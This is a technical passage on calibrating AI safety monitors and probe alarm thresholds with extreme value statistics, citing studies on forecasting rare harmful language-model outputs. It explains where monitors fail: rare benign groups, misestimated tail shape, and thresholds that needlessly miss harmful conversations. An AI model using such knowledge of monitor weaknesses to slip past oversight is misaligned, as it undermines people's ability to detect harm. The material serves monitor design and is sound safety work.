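Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the tails of two reward models' ratings because their theory predicts that heavy-tailed errors can make a chatbot earn high ratings without becoming more useful. A small model based on Pythia rated 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its ratings looked approximately normal. The larger Starling 7B rated 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. These ratings also looked normal, with an upper tail thinner than exponential.

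The third test, with Starling on 30,000 random sequences, was ambiguous. One rating was far above the others, and the Hill estimate of ξ was about 0.20 at the highest levels but unstable at lower ones. This is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the Hill estimate would be positive even for an exponential tail. The team also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling ratings but found no enormous ones. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts.

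These results make a shape parameter near or below zero plausible for a score computed from a whole text, but they don't settle the matter for a monitor. The largest sample had 30,000 texts, too few to show what happens at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Random tokens and one chatbot's output also lack the odd but harmless requests that real users send. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its ratings always have an upper limit. Both they and an operator therefore care about whether the tail behaves like a heavy one over the range that actually occurs.

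### The missing measurement

A short literature search found no study that fitted a generalized Pareto or other extreme value distribution to language-model activations or probe scores. A wider search might find one, but for now operators have no published value of ξ to start from.

A first estimate would not take much data. Distinguishing ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.13, the lowest value in the Student-t table, requires a standard error of about 0.065 and so roughly 240 exceedances. With the fitting threshold at the 98th percentile, that means about 12,000 independent benign conversations. A useful study would fit the tail of the conversation scores on the logit scale for each of several probes, then repeat the fits with different pooling rules, with and without normalisation, and on models with very different outliers, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. It should report ξ at several fitting thresholds, because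 a heavy term with a small weight may only become visible at the higher ones.

Testing the extrapolation itself takes far more data. The researchers would use the small sample to set a threshold for 1 false alarm in 100,000, then check whether it produces about ten alarms in a separate sample of about a million benign conversations. They would also have to read the highest-scoring conversations in both samples to check whether the same topics produce the high scores.

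## Checking whether the fitted tail can be trusted

Maximum likelihood returns a σ and a ξ for any set of excesses, whether or not they follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The worked example put the fitting threshold u at the 98th percentile and got ξ = 0, but a different u would have given a different ξ and therefore a different alarm threshold. An operator therefore needs a reason for choosing u and some evidence that the fitted distribution matches the data above it. Statisticians have good tools for both, but they work only within the range of the data, and the alarm threshold usually lies beyond it.

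### Choosing the fitting threshold

A low threshold u lets scores from the middle of the distribution bias the fitted curve, while a high one leaves few exceedances to fit and so increases sampling error. With 50,000 benign conversations, setting u at the 90th percentile leaves 5,000 exceedances and a standard error of about 0.014 for the shape parameter ξ. At the 99.5th percentile, 250 exceedances remain and the standard error is 0.063.

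Belzile and Davison point out that there is usually no correct u, because distributions change gradually from their middle to their tail. They reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing u, and none was best for every distribution. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, mention two rules of thumb: use the top 10% of the data, or use as many top values as the square root of the sample size. For 50,000 conversations, the first rule gives 5,000 exceedances and the second gives 224.

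A fitted tail can still be accurate enough to use when the estimate of ξ is somewhat biased. Belzile and Davison fitted the distribution to ten million normally distributed values above the 90th percentile, and again above the 99th. The estimates of ξ were −0.12 and −0.09, although the limiting value is 0. Even so, the fitted quantiles stayed close to the true ones down to tail probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. An operator needs the curve to be accurate only as far as the alarm threshold.

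### Mean-excess and stability plots

The oldest aid is the mean-excess plot, which shows, for each level v, the average amount by which scores above v exceed it. If ξ is below 1, the plot should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ) above a suitable u. The line would rise for a heavy tail, fall for a bounded one, and stay flat at 0.8 in the worked example. The analyst sets u to the lowest level above which the plot looks straight.

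The right-hand end of the plot matters most but depends on only a few scores. For the Padua rainfall data, the plot seems to stabilize near 50 mm. An automated version, which fits a line by weighted regression, chose 13.6 mm, although its line ran below every point above 40 mm.

A parameter stability plot shows the estimate of ξ, with its confidence interval, for a range of fitting thresholds u. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, ξ should be the same at every higher threshold. The analyst usually takes the lowest u whose interval contains the estimates at all higher thresholds. The plot can mislead because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so a long level stretch may reflect the same sampling error at many thresholds.

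Sometimes the plot shows that no fitting threshold is safe to use. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) discusses a well-known example, 154 peak flows of the River Nidd. Low fitting thresholds give ξ ≈ 0.5, a very heavy tail, while high ones give ξ ≈ −0.5, a tail with an upper limit. An operator whose probe produces a similar plot should not extrapolate from the fitted tail.

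Plotting the alarm threshold t against u also helps, since t is what the operator will use. On the Padua rainfall data, fourteen methods for choosing u left between 34 and 663 exceedances and gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the once-in-a-century rainfall differed much less, from 108 to 125 mm. The record covers 139 summers, so estimating that level requires hardly any extrapolation. The same spread in ξ would matter far more for an alarm threshold well above the highest benign score.

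### Automating the choice and keeping its uncertainty

Murphy and colleagues automate the choice of threshold u by measuring how well the curve fits at each candidate. They draw 100 resamples of the excesses, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to each, and average the absolute gaps between the resample's quantiles and the fitted ones. They then choose the u with the smallest average gap. Resampling increases the average gap at very high thresholds, because fits to a handful of excesses vary widely.

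Analysts usually treat the chosen u as if they had known it all along, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Murphy and colleagues correct this with a double bootstrap:

1. Resample the whole dataset, with replacement, 200 times.
2. Choose u afresh in each resample and fit the tail above it.
3. Simulate 200 new sets of excesses from each fit, and refit the distribution to each set.
4. Calculate the quantile of interest from all 40,000 fits, and take the range that covers the middle 95%.

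Murphy and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 values whose tail really was generalized Pareto. The 95% intervals that treated the threshold u as known contained the true 1-in-100,000 level only 79% of the time. The double bootstrap raised this to 94% but made the intervals about 60% wider. In samples of 2,000 normally distributed values, the intervals that treated u as known contained the true 1-in-200,000 level 51% of the time, and the double bootstrap raised this only to 76%. Murphy and colleagues suggest that no threshold in a sample of realistic size is high enough to remove the bias for such data.

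A simpler safeguard is to fix several values of u before looking at the tail. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) did this for a check that detects faulty matrix multiplications on a graphics processor. The check computes the same sums in two ways and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Rounding causes small differences even on healthy hardware, and Khosla wanted at most one false alarm in a million multiplications. Khosla fixed u at the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of an initial run and fitted the tail above each. Under a rule written in advance, if the resulting alarm thresholds differed by more than a factor of two, they were to be treated as untrustworthy and not averaged.

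A ratio makes no sense for logits, because adding a constant to every score would change the ratio. For a probe, the operator could instead calculate the false-alarm rate that each fit predicts at the same threshold t, and decide in advance how much the rates may differ.

### Quantile plots and the Anderson-Darling test

Estimates of ξ can be stable even when the fitted curve is a bad fit. A quantile plot checks the fit directly by plotting the i-th smallest of the k excesses against the i/(k + 1) quantile of the fitted distribution. If the fit is good, the points lie near the diagonal. Simulating many samples from the fitted distribution and refitting each one shows how far the points may stray by chance. The highest scores vary so much between samples that the last few points give little evidence for or against the curve.

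The Anderson-Darling test reduces the comparison to one number. Let zᵢ be the probability that the fitted distribution gives to values below the i-th smallest excess. The statistic is

A² = −k − (1/k)·Σ (2i − 1)·[ln zᵢ + ln(1 − z_(k+1−i))],

summed over i from 1 to k. It is large when the zᵢ are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithms give extra weight to both ends. The analyst rejects the fit if A² is larger than chance would explain. Standard tables for this test don't apply, because the curve was fitted to the same excesses, so Bader and colleagues simulated two million values of A² for each of a range of shapes. Rounding also upsets the test, which is another reason not to compute a probe's scores in 16-bit arithmetic.

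Bader and colleagues found this test the most powerful of four in most cases, but it misses some dangerous misfits. They drew half of each sample from a distribution with ξ = 0 and half from one with ξ = 0.4. With 400 exceedances, the test rejected the fit in only 10.8% of samples, compared with the 5% expected when the fitted model is correct.

An operator who misses this mixture and fits a single generalized Pareto distribution to a very large sample of it will get ξ ≈ 0.27. If the alarm threshold is set where this fit predicts that 1 in 2,000 exceedances will pass, about 1 in 750 will actually pass, giving nearly three times the planned number of false alarms. Benign conversations on different subjects could easily form a mixture like this.

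Passing the test is therefore little evidence that the fit holds for scores beyond the data. In the worked example, half of the 1,000 excesses are below 0.55 logits, while the fitted alarm threshold is 6.08 logits above u, so the test almost entirely measures the fit far below the threshold.

### Three false findings in toxicity scores

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how these problems arise with language models. The scores came from external classifiers that rated the models' text, not from activations, so the values of ξ give an operator no information about a probe. However, an operator could make the same mistakes.

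Zhou asked whether ξ can distinguish models that look equally toxic by simpler measures. Four open models, with about 3 to 12 billion parameters, each continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that may lead to offensive text. The classifier Detoxify gave each continuation a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

Before the full runs, Zhou fixed a series of gates that any claimed difference had to pass:

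- The two models must have nearly the same average score and nearly the same average over their worst tenth.
- Each must have at least 500 exceedances.
- Each fit must pass the Anderson-Darling test.
- Each ξ must change by less than 0.05 when u moves two percentile points up or down.

A pair that passed all of these also needed values of ξ more than 0.10 apart, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

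With 30,000 prompts, adding noise to the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B barely changed the estimate of ξ. The two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had suggested an increase from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fit in the pilot passed the Anderson-Darling test comfortably. But with u at the 95th percentile, each pilot estimate used only 100 exceedances, and the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, almost as large as the difference of 0.28.

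These high values of ξ were misleading. With u at the 95th percentile, the estimates for the four models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. The Anderson-Darling test rejected three of the four fits. With u at the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01, which would mean an abrupt upper limit. Zhou traced the problem to the scale of the scores. They are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, and 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99th percentile were over 0.9.

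The sigmoid explains both readings. When the probability is small, the sigmoid is close to eˢ, where s is the logit. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale 1, these small probabilities have a Pareto tail with ξ = 1. Near the cap, the probability's distance from 1 is close to e^(−s), so the same logits give ξ = −1. The same light tail in the logits can therefore look extremely heavy or sharply bounded in the probabilities, depending on the fitting threshold.

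Zhou converted the probabilities back to logits, s = ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, and fitted the tails again. With the threshold u at the 99th percentile, the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.18 to −0.004, so the tails were no longer heavy, and all four fits passed the test. However, each fit used only about 300 exceedances, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500, and Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the results. The fits are good evidence against ξ ≈ 1, but they don't estimate ξ precisely.

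One more false finding appeared even on the logit scale. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five fitting thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and passed every gate except stability. No pair passed at any other threshold. Across a wider scan of thresholds, each model's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so a gap of this size at one threshold could easily be noise, and reporting only the most interesting threshold would have presented it as a real difference.

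No pair passed all the gates, but the models' tails may still differ, because only one pair had averages similar enough for the comparison to count. That pair differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, just under the minimum of 0.10.

Zhou also scored the same texts by their average negative log-likelihood under a language model, which is higher when the tokens are less probable. This score has no upper limit, yet the Anderson-Darling test rejected the fit for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. Many of the highest-scoring texts were fragments of computer code, website boilerplate or leftover formatting, unlike the other continuations. Changing the scale can't fix a tail that mixes different kinds of text, and a probe's benign scores may have such a tail too.

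### How many exceedances a comparison needs

Zhou's sample-size formula follows from the standard error of ξ. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two tails, each sample needs at least

2·(z₁ + z₂)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. When ξ is near zero, the formula comes to about 15.7/Δ².

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances in each sample | Units in each sample, with u at the 95th percentile |
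|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers are minimums, and Zhou's rule is stricter because it also requires separate confidence intervals and a difference above 0.10. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per sample, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time. Heavy tails also need more data. At ξ = 0.9, the factor (1 + ξ)² multiplies the requirement by 3.6. An operator can use the formula to plan a comparison between two pooling rules, or between a probe's scores before and after a model update.

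### Counting alarms on held-out units

For a probe, Zhou's results suggest fitting the tail to the logits before any sigmoid is applied, fixing u in advance, and reporting ξ over a range of u instead of at one value. But the most direct check is to hold out some benign units, fit the tail to the rest, and compare the number of alarms the held-out units produce with the number predicted from the fit.

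Suppose the operator in the worked example scores another 50,000 benign conversations. The fit predicts that 50 will score above 5.40 and 5 above 7.24. If the fit is right, the first count should usually fall between 37 and 64, and the second between 1 and 10. The real ranges are slightly wider because the fit has sampling error of its own. A count of 14 above 7.24 would suggest that the tail is heavier than the fitted one.

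At the alarm threshold of 9.08, the expected number of alarms under the fit is 0.5. The most likely result is therefore no alarms, and observing none would be only weak evidence that the fitted tail can be trusted.

| True false-alarm rate | Expected alarms in 50,000 | Chance of no alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 6 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
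| 10 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

Even if the true rate were three times the target, the operator would have more than a one-in-five chance of seeing no alarms. Confirming the target would take about 300,000 conversations, as many as an order-statistic threshold needs, and an operator with that many would not need to extrapolate.

Alarms that do occur are more informative, because three or more in 50,000 would happen only about 1.4% of the time if the target rate were correct. In Khosla's results, for example, the alarm threshold for the matrix check was 3.14 millionths, but the largest difference in one run of 2,000 healthy multiplications was 3.25 millionths. Khosla notes that the threshold lies between this value and the maximum of a smaller run, and concludes that neither run produced the threshold by accident. But if the false-alarm rate were one in a million, the chance of any false alarm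 in 2,000 multiplications would be about 0.2%, so the true rate may be far above the target.

The held-out units must not be used in any earlier decision, including the choice of u. If an operator raises the threshold after a bad count and then tests it on the same units, the new count will look better than it should. As with the probe's training data, related conversations should not be split between the two samples.

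### An operating point without a guarantee

In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) propose modelling physical systems such as cars, robots and power grids with several small models, each valid under known conditions. A monitor raises an alarm when none of the models explains the measurements. They suggest setting the monitor's threshold with a generalized Pareto fit but, sensibly given these limits, call the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

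Their validation protocol applies almost unchanged to a probe:

1. Choose candidate values of u with mean-excess and stability plots.
2. Fit the tail, and carry the uncertainty of σ and ξ through to the alarm threshold.
3. Allow for dependence between successive scores, for instance by declustering.
4. Judge the fit from plots, from its sensitivity to u, and from tests that account for the fitted parameters.
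5. Test the threshold once on untouched data, and report the false-alarm rate with a confidence interval.
6. Repeat the process for different operating conditions and realistic changes in them.

Under the proposed protocol, the calibration would be refuted if the observed error rate fell outside its stated uncertainty, or if the result changed markedly with u. The protocol comes from a position paper that does not test it on a real system. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the fifth step would usually produce an interval from zero to several times the target, which accurately reflects what the operator knows.

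A formal guarantee requires assumptions that the data can't confirm. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study the mirror-image problem of setting a threshold so that a classifier misses fewer than 1 in N harmful cases, given only N examples. They prove that the miss rate stays below this level with high probability if ξ is at most zero and the tail approaches the generalized Pareto form quickly. They note that log-normal data violate the second assumption, and they call their analysis an optimistic scenario.

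If the fit is unstable, Spotorno and colleagues recommend recalibrating or falling back on a more cautious policy. For a probe, the natural fallback is an order-statistic threshold with a higher false-alarm rate, one that the benign sample is large enough to estimate directly.

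## How far beyond the data the fit can be extended

The alarm threshold in the worked example, 9.08, is slightly above the highest score that a sample of 50,000 benign conversations would typically contain. Almost no data lie near that threshold, so the fitted curve's accuracy there depends on how well the 1,000 scores above u = 3.0 determine the shape ξ. Even a precise estimate of ξ can be misleading if the scores only roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution, or if the scores of a few unusual benign conversations follow a different distribution from the rest.

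### How an error in ξ grows

The table uses u = 3.0, σ = 0.8 and ζ = 0.02 from the worked example and varies only ξ. The last column applies when the operator used ξ = 0 but the true value is 0.1.

| Target false-alarm rate | Threshold, ξ = −0.1 | Threshold, ξ = 0 | Threshold, ξ = 0.1 | Actual rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.79 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 6.29 | 7.24 | 8.59 | 2.8 |
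| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 7.26 | 9.08 | 12.11 | 7.0 |
| 0.0001% | 8.03 | 10.92 | 16.54 | 20 |

Underestimating ξ by 0.1 hardly matters at a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, but it multiplies the false alarms by seven at a target of 1 in 100,000. Overestimating ξ is harder to notice. If the true ξ is −0.1, a threshold of 9.08 produces about one false alarm in 79 million conversations. A threshold of 7.26 would meet the target, so the monitor needlessly misses every harmful conversation that scores between 7.26 and 9.08.

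The table exaggerates the effect of sampling error because it holds σ fixed. In a real fit, the errors in σ and ξ partly cancel. An error of 0.1 in ξ is about one standard error with 100 exceedances but about three with 1,000, so it would be unusual in the larger sample.

### Intervals for the threshold

A standard approximation called the delta method combines the errors in σ, ξ and ζ into one standard error for the threshold. When ξ is near zero, it gives

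SE(t) ≈ (σ/√k)·√(2L² − L³ + L⁴/4 + 1), where L = ln(ζ/p).

L measures how far the operator extends the curve. For a target of 1 in 100,000, it is ln 2,000, or 7.6. The L⁴ term comes from the uncertainty in ξ and is the largest term when L is large. The next table applies the formula to the worked example, assuming the tail is exponential. In about 95% of samples, the actual false-alarm rate would be within the stated factor of the target, above or below.

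| Target false-alarm rate | Standard error of the threshold | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.57 | 4 |
| 0.0001% | 1.02 | 12 |

If the operator knew that the shape parameter ξ was exactly zero, the factor at 1 in 100,000 would be 1.6 instead of 4, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating ξ.

An order-statistic threshold at the second- or third-highest of the 50,000 scores would also be precise to within about a factor of 4, but its average false-alarm rate would be 4 to 6 in 100,000. So the tail model lets the operator aim for a rate about five times lower with the same relative precision. This gain is much smaller than one would expect from the smooth fitted curve. To get within a factor of 2 of a target rate of 1 in 100,000, the operator would need about 200,000 conversations with the tail model and about 850,000 without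 it.

The delta method gives a symmetric 95% interval for the threshold, from 8.0 to 10.2, but the uncertainty is lopsided because a slightly heavier tail raises the threshold more than a slightly lighter one lowers it. A profile-likelihood interval allows for this. For each candidate threshold t, the operator finds the highest log-likelihood among all pairs of σ and ξ that produce t, and includes t in the interval if that value is within 1.92 of the overall maximum (half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom). If the 1,000 excesses closely follow an exponential distribution, the interval runs from about 8.2 to 10.5.

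A bootstrap interval needs less theory. The operator refits the tail to a thousand or more resamples of the 50,000 conversations and takes the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds. But no resample can contain a score above the highest one observed, so the upper end of the interval may be too low.

An operator who wants to be reasonably sure of meeting the target can set the threshold at an upper confidence limit instead of the best estimate. The one-sided 95% profile-likelihood limit is about 10.2. If the tail is exponential, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is about a quarter of the target. This limit is the closest equivalent of the high-confidence guarantee for an order-statistic threshold, but its confidence level holds only for large samples and only if the tail follows a GPD.

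### Bias when the tail is normal

None of these intervals accounts for bias. Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution exactly and the operator has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. Then 1 in 100,000 benign conversations scores above 4.26.

For a GPD, the probability of scoring above x divided by the density at x is a straight line in x, with value σ at the fitting threshold and slope ξ. For a standard normal distribution, this ratio follows a curve. At the 98th percentile, where x is 2.05, the ratio is 0.413 and its slope is −0.152. A GPD with σ = 0.413 and ξ = −0.152 therefore matches the normal tail closely just above the 98th percentile, but further up its tail is lighter than the normal tail.

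| Tail model above the 98th percentile | ξ | σ | Threshold | Actual rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD matched at the 98th percentile | −0.15 | 0.41 | 3.92 | 4.5 |
| GPD fitted to all the excesses | −0.11 | 0.41 | 4.14 | 1.8 |
| Exponential fitted to the average excess | 0 | 0.37 | 4.84 | 1/16 |
| Exponential matched at the 98th percentile | 0 | 0.41 | 5.19 | about 1/100 |

The second row, which uses probability-weighted moments, does better than the first because the higher scores also influence the fit. Its error still grows with distance, from 1.2 times the target rate at 1 in 10,000 to 3.6 times at 1 in a million.

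The exponential models use the theoretically correct limit, ξ = 0, but do far worse because that limit poorly describes any part of the tail an operator will see. The slope of the ratio is roughly −1/x² for large x, so bringing it to −0.025 would require a fitting threshold near 6, which about one score in a billion exceeds. More data allow a higher threshold u, but they reduce this kind of bias very slowly.

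Extending a fit from the 98th percentile to 1 in 100,000 can thus be off by a factor of about 2 for a normal distribution, even without sampling error. The error for real scores may be smaller or larger.

### Rare benign groups

A probe for dangerous requests may give high scores to a few kinds of harmless user, such as a security researcher who pastes working exploit code and asks for an explanation, or a crime writer who asks how a character could poison someone without being caught. If such users are rare, their conversations form a second tail that cannot be estimated from ordinary conversations.

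Suppose crime writers account for 1 in 20,000 benign conversations, and half of their conversations score above 9.08. All other conversations follow the worked example. The crime writers add 2.5 false alarms per 100,000 conversations to the 1 that the operator planned for, so the true rate is 3.5 times the target.

A sample of 50,000 would contain two or three of these conversations on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. Each one that scores near 9 raises the estimate of ξ by about 0.014 and the alarm threshold by about 0.3. Two or three together raise the estimate of ξ by roughly one standard error, which looks like ordinary sampling variation. A quantile plot wouldn't help much in detecting them, because its last few points vary a lot even without them.

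The theorem behind the GPD still applies to the whole mixture of users, but it describes the tail above the level where crime writers dominate, and the sample has only one or two scores there. To meet the target, the operator needs a threshold that at most one in five of the crime writers' conversations exceed. That threshold depends on how their scores are spread, and two or three conversations are too few to estimate the spread.

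Gruffaz and colleagues note a limitation of their method for setting thresholds from extreme values, which is that it implicitly assumes data with a single peak. They suggest that data with several peaks may need sorting into clusters first, although they saw little sign of this problem in their experiments.

For a monitor, the best remedy is probably to read the highest-scoring benign conversations, look for a shared subject, and then collect more conversations of that kind. If group g makes up a share w_g of benign traffic, the overall false-alarm rate is

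P(S > t) = Σ w_g·P(S > t | group g).

From a few hundred conversations with crime writers, the operator could estimate fairly well the score that one in five of those conversations exceeds. The operator also needs the group's share of traffic, and could estimate it with a keyword search or account information, which can cover far more conversations than anyone could read. This works only for groups that the operator has thought of or already seen, so it doesn't cover an unexpected group that first appears after deployment.

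### Extreme conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal calibration on n scores gives no finite threshold when the target exceedance probability p is below 1/(n + 1). In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) replace the missing order statistic with a quantile of a fitted GPD. They wanted prediction intervals that the real value of a quantity such as river flow would very rarely fall outside. Their score measures how far the real value lies above a model's prediction, and they need a level that a new score will exceed with probability at most p, which is also the requirement for an alarm threshold.

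They do not use the GPD's best estimate, because it can be too low. Their rule splits the target into two parts, p₁ and p₂, which can each be p/2:

1. Find the level that a score exceeds with probability p₁, according to the fitted tail.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for that level with coverage 1 − p₂.
3. Use the upper end of the interval as the threshold.

If the interval contains the true level, its upper end is at least as high as that level, so a new score stays below the upper end with probability at least 1 − p₁. The new score is independent of the calibration data, so the probability that the interval contains the true level and the new score stays below the upper end is at least (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is at least 1 − p.

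For a target of 1 in 100,000, the second step calls for a 99.9995% interval. In the worked example, a profile-likelihood interval at that level puts the threshold at roughly 16, compared with a best estimate of 9.08. If the tail is exponential, the monitor would raise a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 100 million benign conversations, and its recall could be close to zero. The rule is so cautious because the proof in effect treats every sample in which the interval misses the true level as if all benign conversations would raise an alarm, when in most of those samples the false-alarm rate would be only somewhat too high. The one-sided 95% limit of 10.2 seems a more practical choice for a monitor.

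Pasche and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data with 1,000, about 3,200 or 10,000 calibration points and targets from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They always fitted the tail above the 95th percentile, so they had 50 to 500 exceedances. They repeated each setting 100 times and compared three kinds of confidence interval.

With heavy-tailed Student t noise, the GPD point estimate gave too many exceedances in small samples and at the strictest targets. The profile-likelihood version met the target on average in every setting when the underlying predictions were correct. The bootstrap and delta-method versions slightly missed the strictest targets. When a neural network supplied the predictions, the profile-likelihood version also slightly missed the target, but only with 10,000 points and a target of 1 in 100,000. With normal noise, all three of these versions were more conservative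 than necessary.

The profile-likelihood calculation can fail numerically. It failed in 85% of the repetitions with the strictest target and 1,000 points, which leave only 50 exceedances to fit. It failed in at most 2% with about 3,200 points and never with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues recommend trying a slightly different fitting threshold after a failure, then using the bootstrap if that also fails.

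They also applied the method to the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily records for calibration and the next 38 for testing. Because floods are seasonal, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year. Their intervals met every target, down to 1 exceedance in 10,000 days, for each prediction model they tried. But at that level they expected only 1.4 exceedances in the test period, so the result is weak evidence about the true rate. They left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much.

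### Which guarantees are asymptotic

The inequality in the proof holds exactly for any sample size, but it assumes that the confidence interval has its nominal coverage. With a GPD, the interval reaches that coverage only asymptotically, as the sample and the number of exceedances grow and the fitting threshold rises. Pasche and colleagues state that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. They add that no method can give such a guarantee beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

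Engelke and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general, though their review also describes finite-sample bounds for some other problems involving extremes, such as classifying points with unusually large inputs. Those bounds depend on the number of extreme observations k, not on the full sample size n. They limit a classifier's average error among large inputs, but not the probability of passing a level that no observation has reached.

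The theorem of Gruffaz and colleagues comes closest to what an operator would want. It covers error rates that shrink faster than 1/N as the sample grows, given a light tail and fast convergence. In practice, when the tail looks exponential, they take roughly the √N highest scores, calculate their average excess, and place the threshold a multiple of this average above the highest score. The theorem does not give an operator a usable number for a particular sample, because its error term contains an unspecified function of N. They present the theorem mainly to motivate the design of their algorithm.

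Their simulations used samples of 25, 100 and 500 from an exponential distribution and from a GPD with ξ almost exactly zero. The error rate stayed in line with 1/(N ln N), which is about 1 in 3,100 for N = 500. Because that rate is only six times lower than 1/N and the simulated data satisfied the assumptions almost perfectly, these tests provide little evidence about the effects of slow convergence.

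One study used real data to try to identify public employees at risk of corruption while missing almost none of the real cases. Thresholds set at the most extreme training cases missed an average of 1.6 of about 86 real cases per test set. The study's own method, which also selects which variables to use, missed 0.1, but it cleared only about 860 people per test set, compared with about 1,740 for the other thresholds. For a monitor, the equivalent drawback is lower recall.

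### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the best test of this kind of extrapolation on language models. They wanted to predict from a small evaluation whether a model would do something dangerous over many more queries. For each query they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In the main experiments, this was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas.

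They converted each probability q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), and assumed that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. This is an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

One of their forecasts is very close to an operator's problem. From m evaluation queries, they predicted what share of queries would have a key-word probability above a chosen level, in cases where that share was smaller than 1 in m. With m between 100 and 1,000, the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 6 to 7. A forecast from a normal distribution was wrong by a factor of 2,000 with 100 queries and 11,000 with 1,000. It got worse with more data because the bulk of the scores determines the fit, and the bulk was a poor guide to the tail.

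When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the typical error of the tail method fell to a factor of about 2.4. Much of the original error was therefore noise from fitting a line to ten points. An operator has only one benign sample, so cannot average forecasts across samples, but can fit the tail to many more than ten exceedances.

They also forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10, and 2 means a factor of 100.

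| Evaluation queries | 10,000 new queries | 50,000 new queries | 90,000 new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Using more evaluation queries clearly reduced the error, but the error did not grow steadily with how far the fit was extended. The last two columns are noisy because 100,000 queries per substance are enough for only one test of that size. The highest probability in a set of queries is also random, so even a perfect model of the tail would make errors in predicting it.

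Overall, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from the normal distribution. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error for safety. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extended further beyond the data.

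These results show that extending a tail by one or two powers of ten can give a useful rough answer for a language model, but they do not support setting a false-alarm rate to within a factor of two. The conditions were also favourable, because the evaluation and test queries for each substance came from the same model and prompt. Real traffic is more varied and more likely to contain rare groups. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between evaluation and deployment queries. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and a check of the tail's shape to future forecasts.

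### Sampling the rare region directly

In some problems one can avoid extrapolation by making the rare event common and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this idea, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They altered the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, and drew k answers x₁, …, x_k from this unsafe version. Their estimate is

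(1/k)·Σ h(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the unsafe model. An answer that the unsafe model gives a thousand times as often counts for a thousandth as much. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

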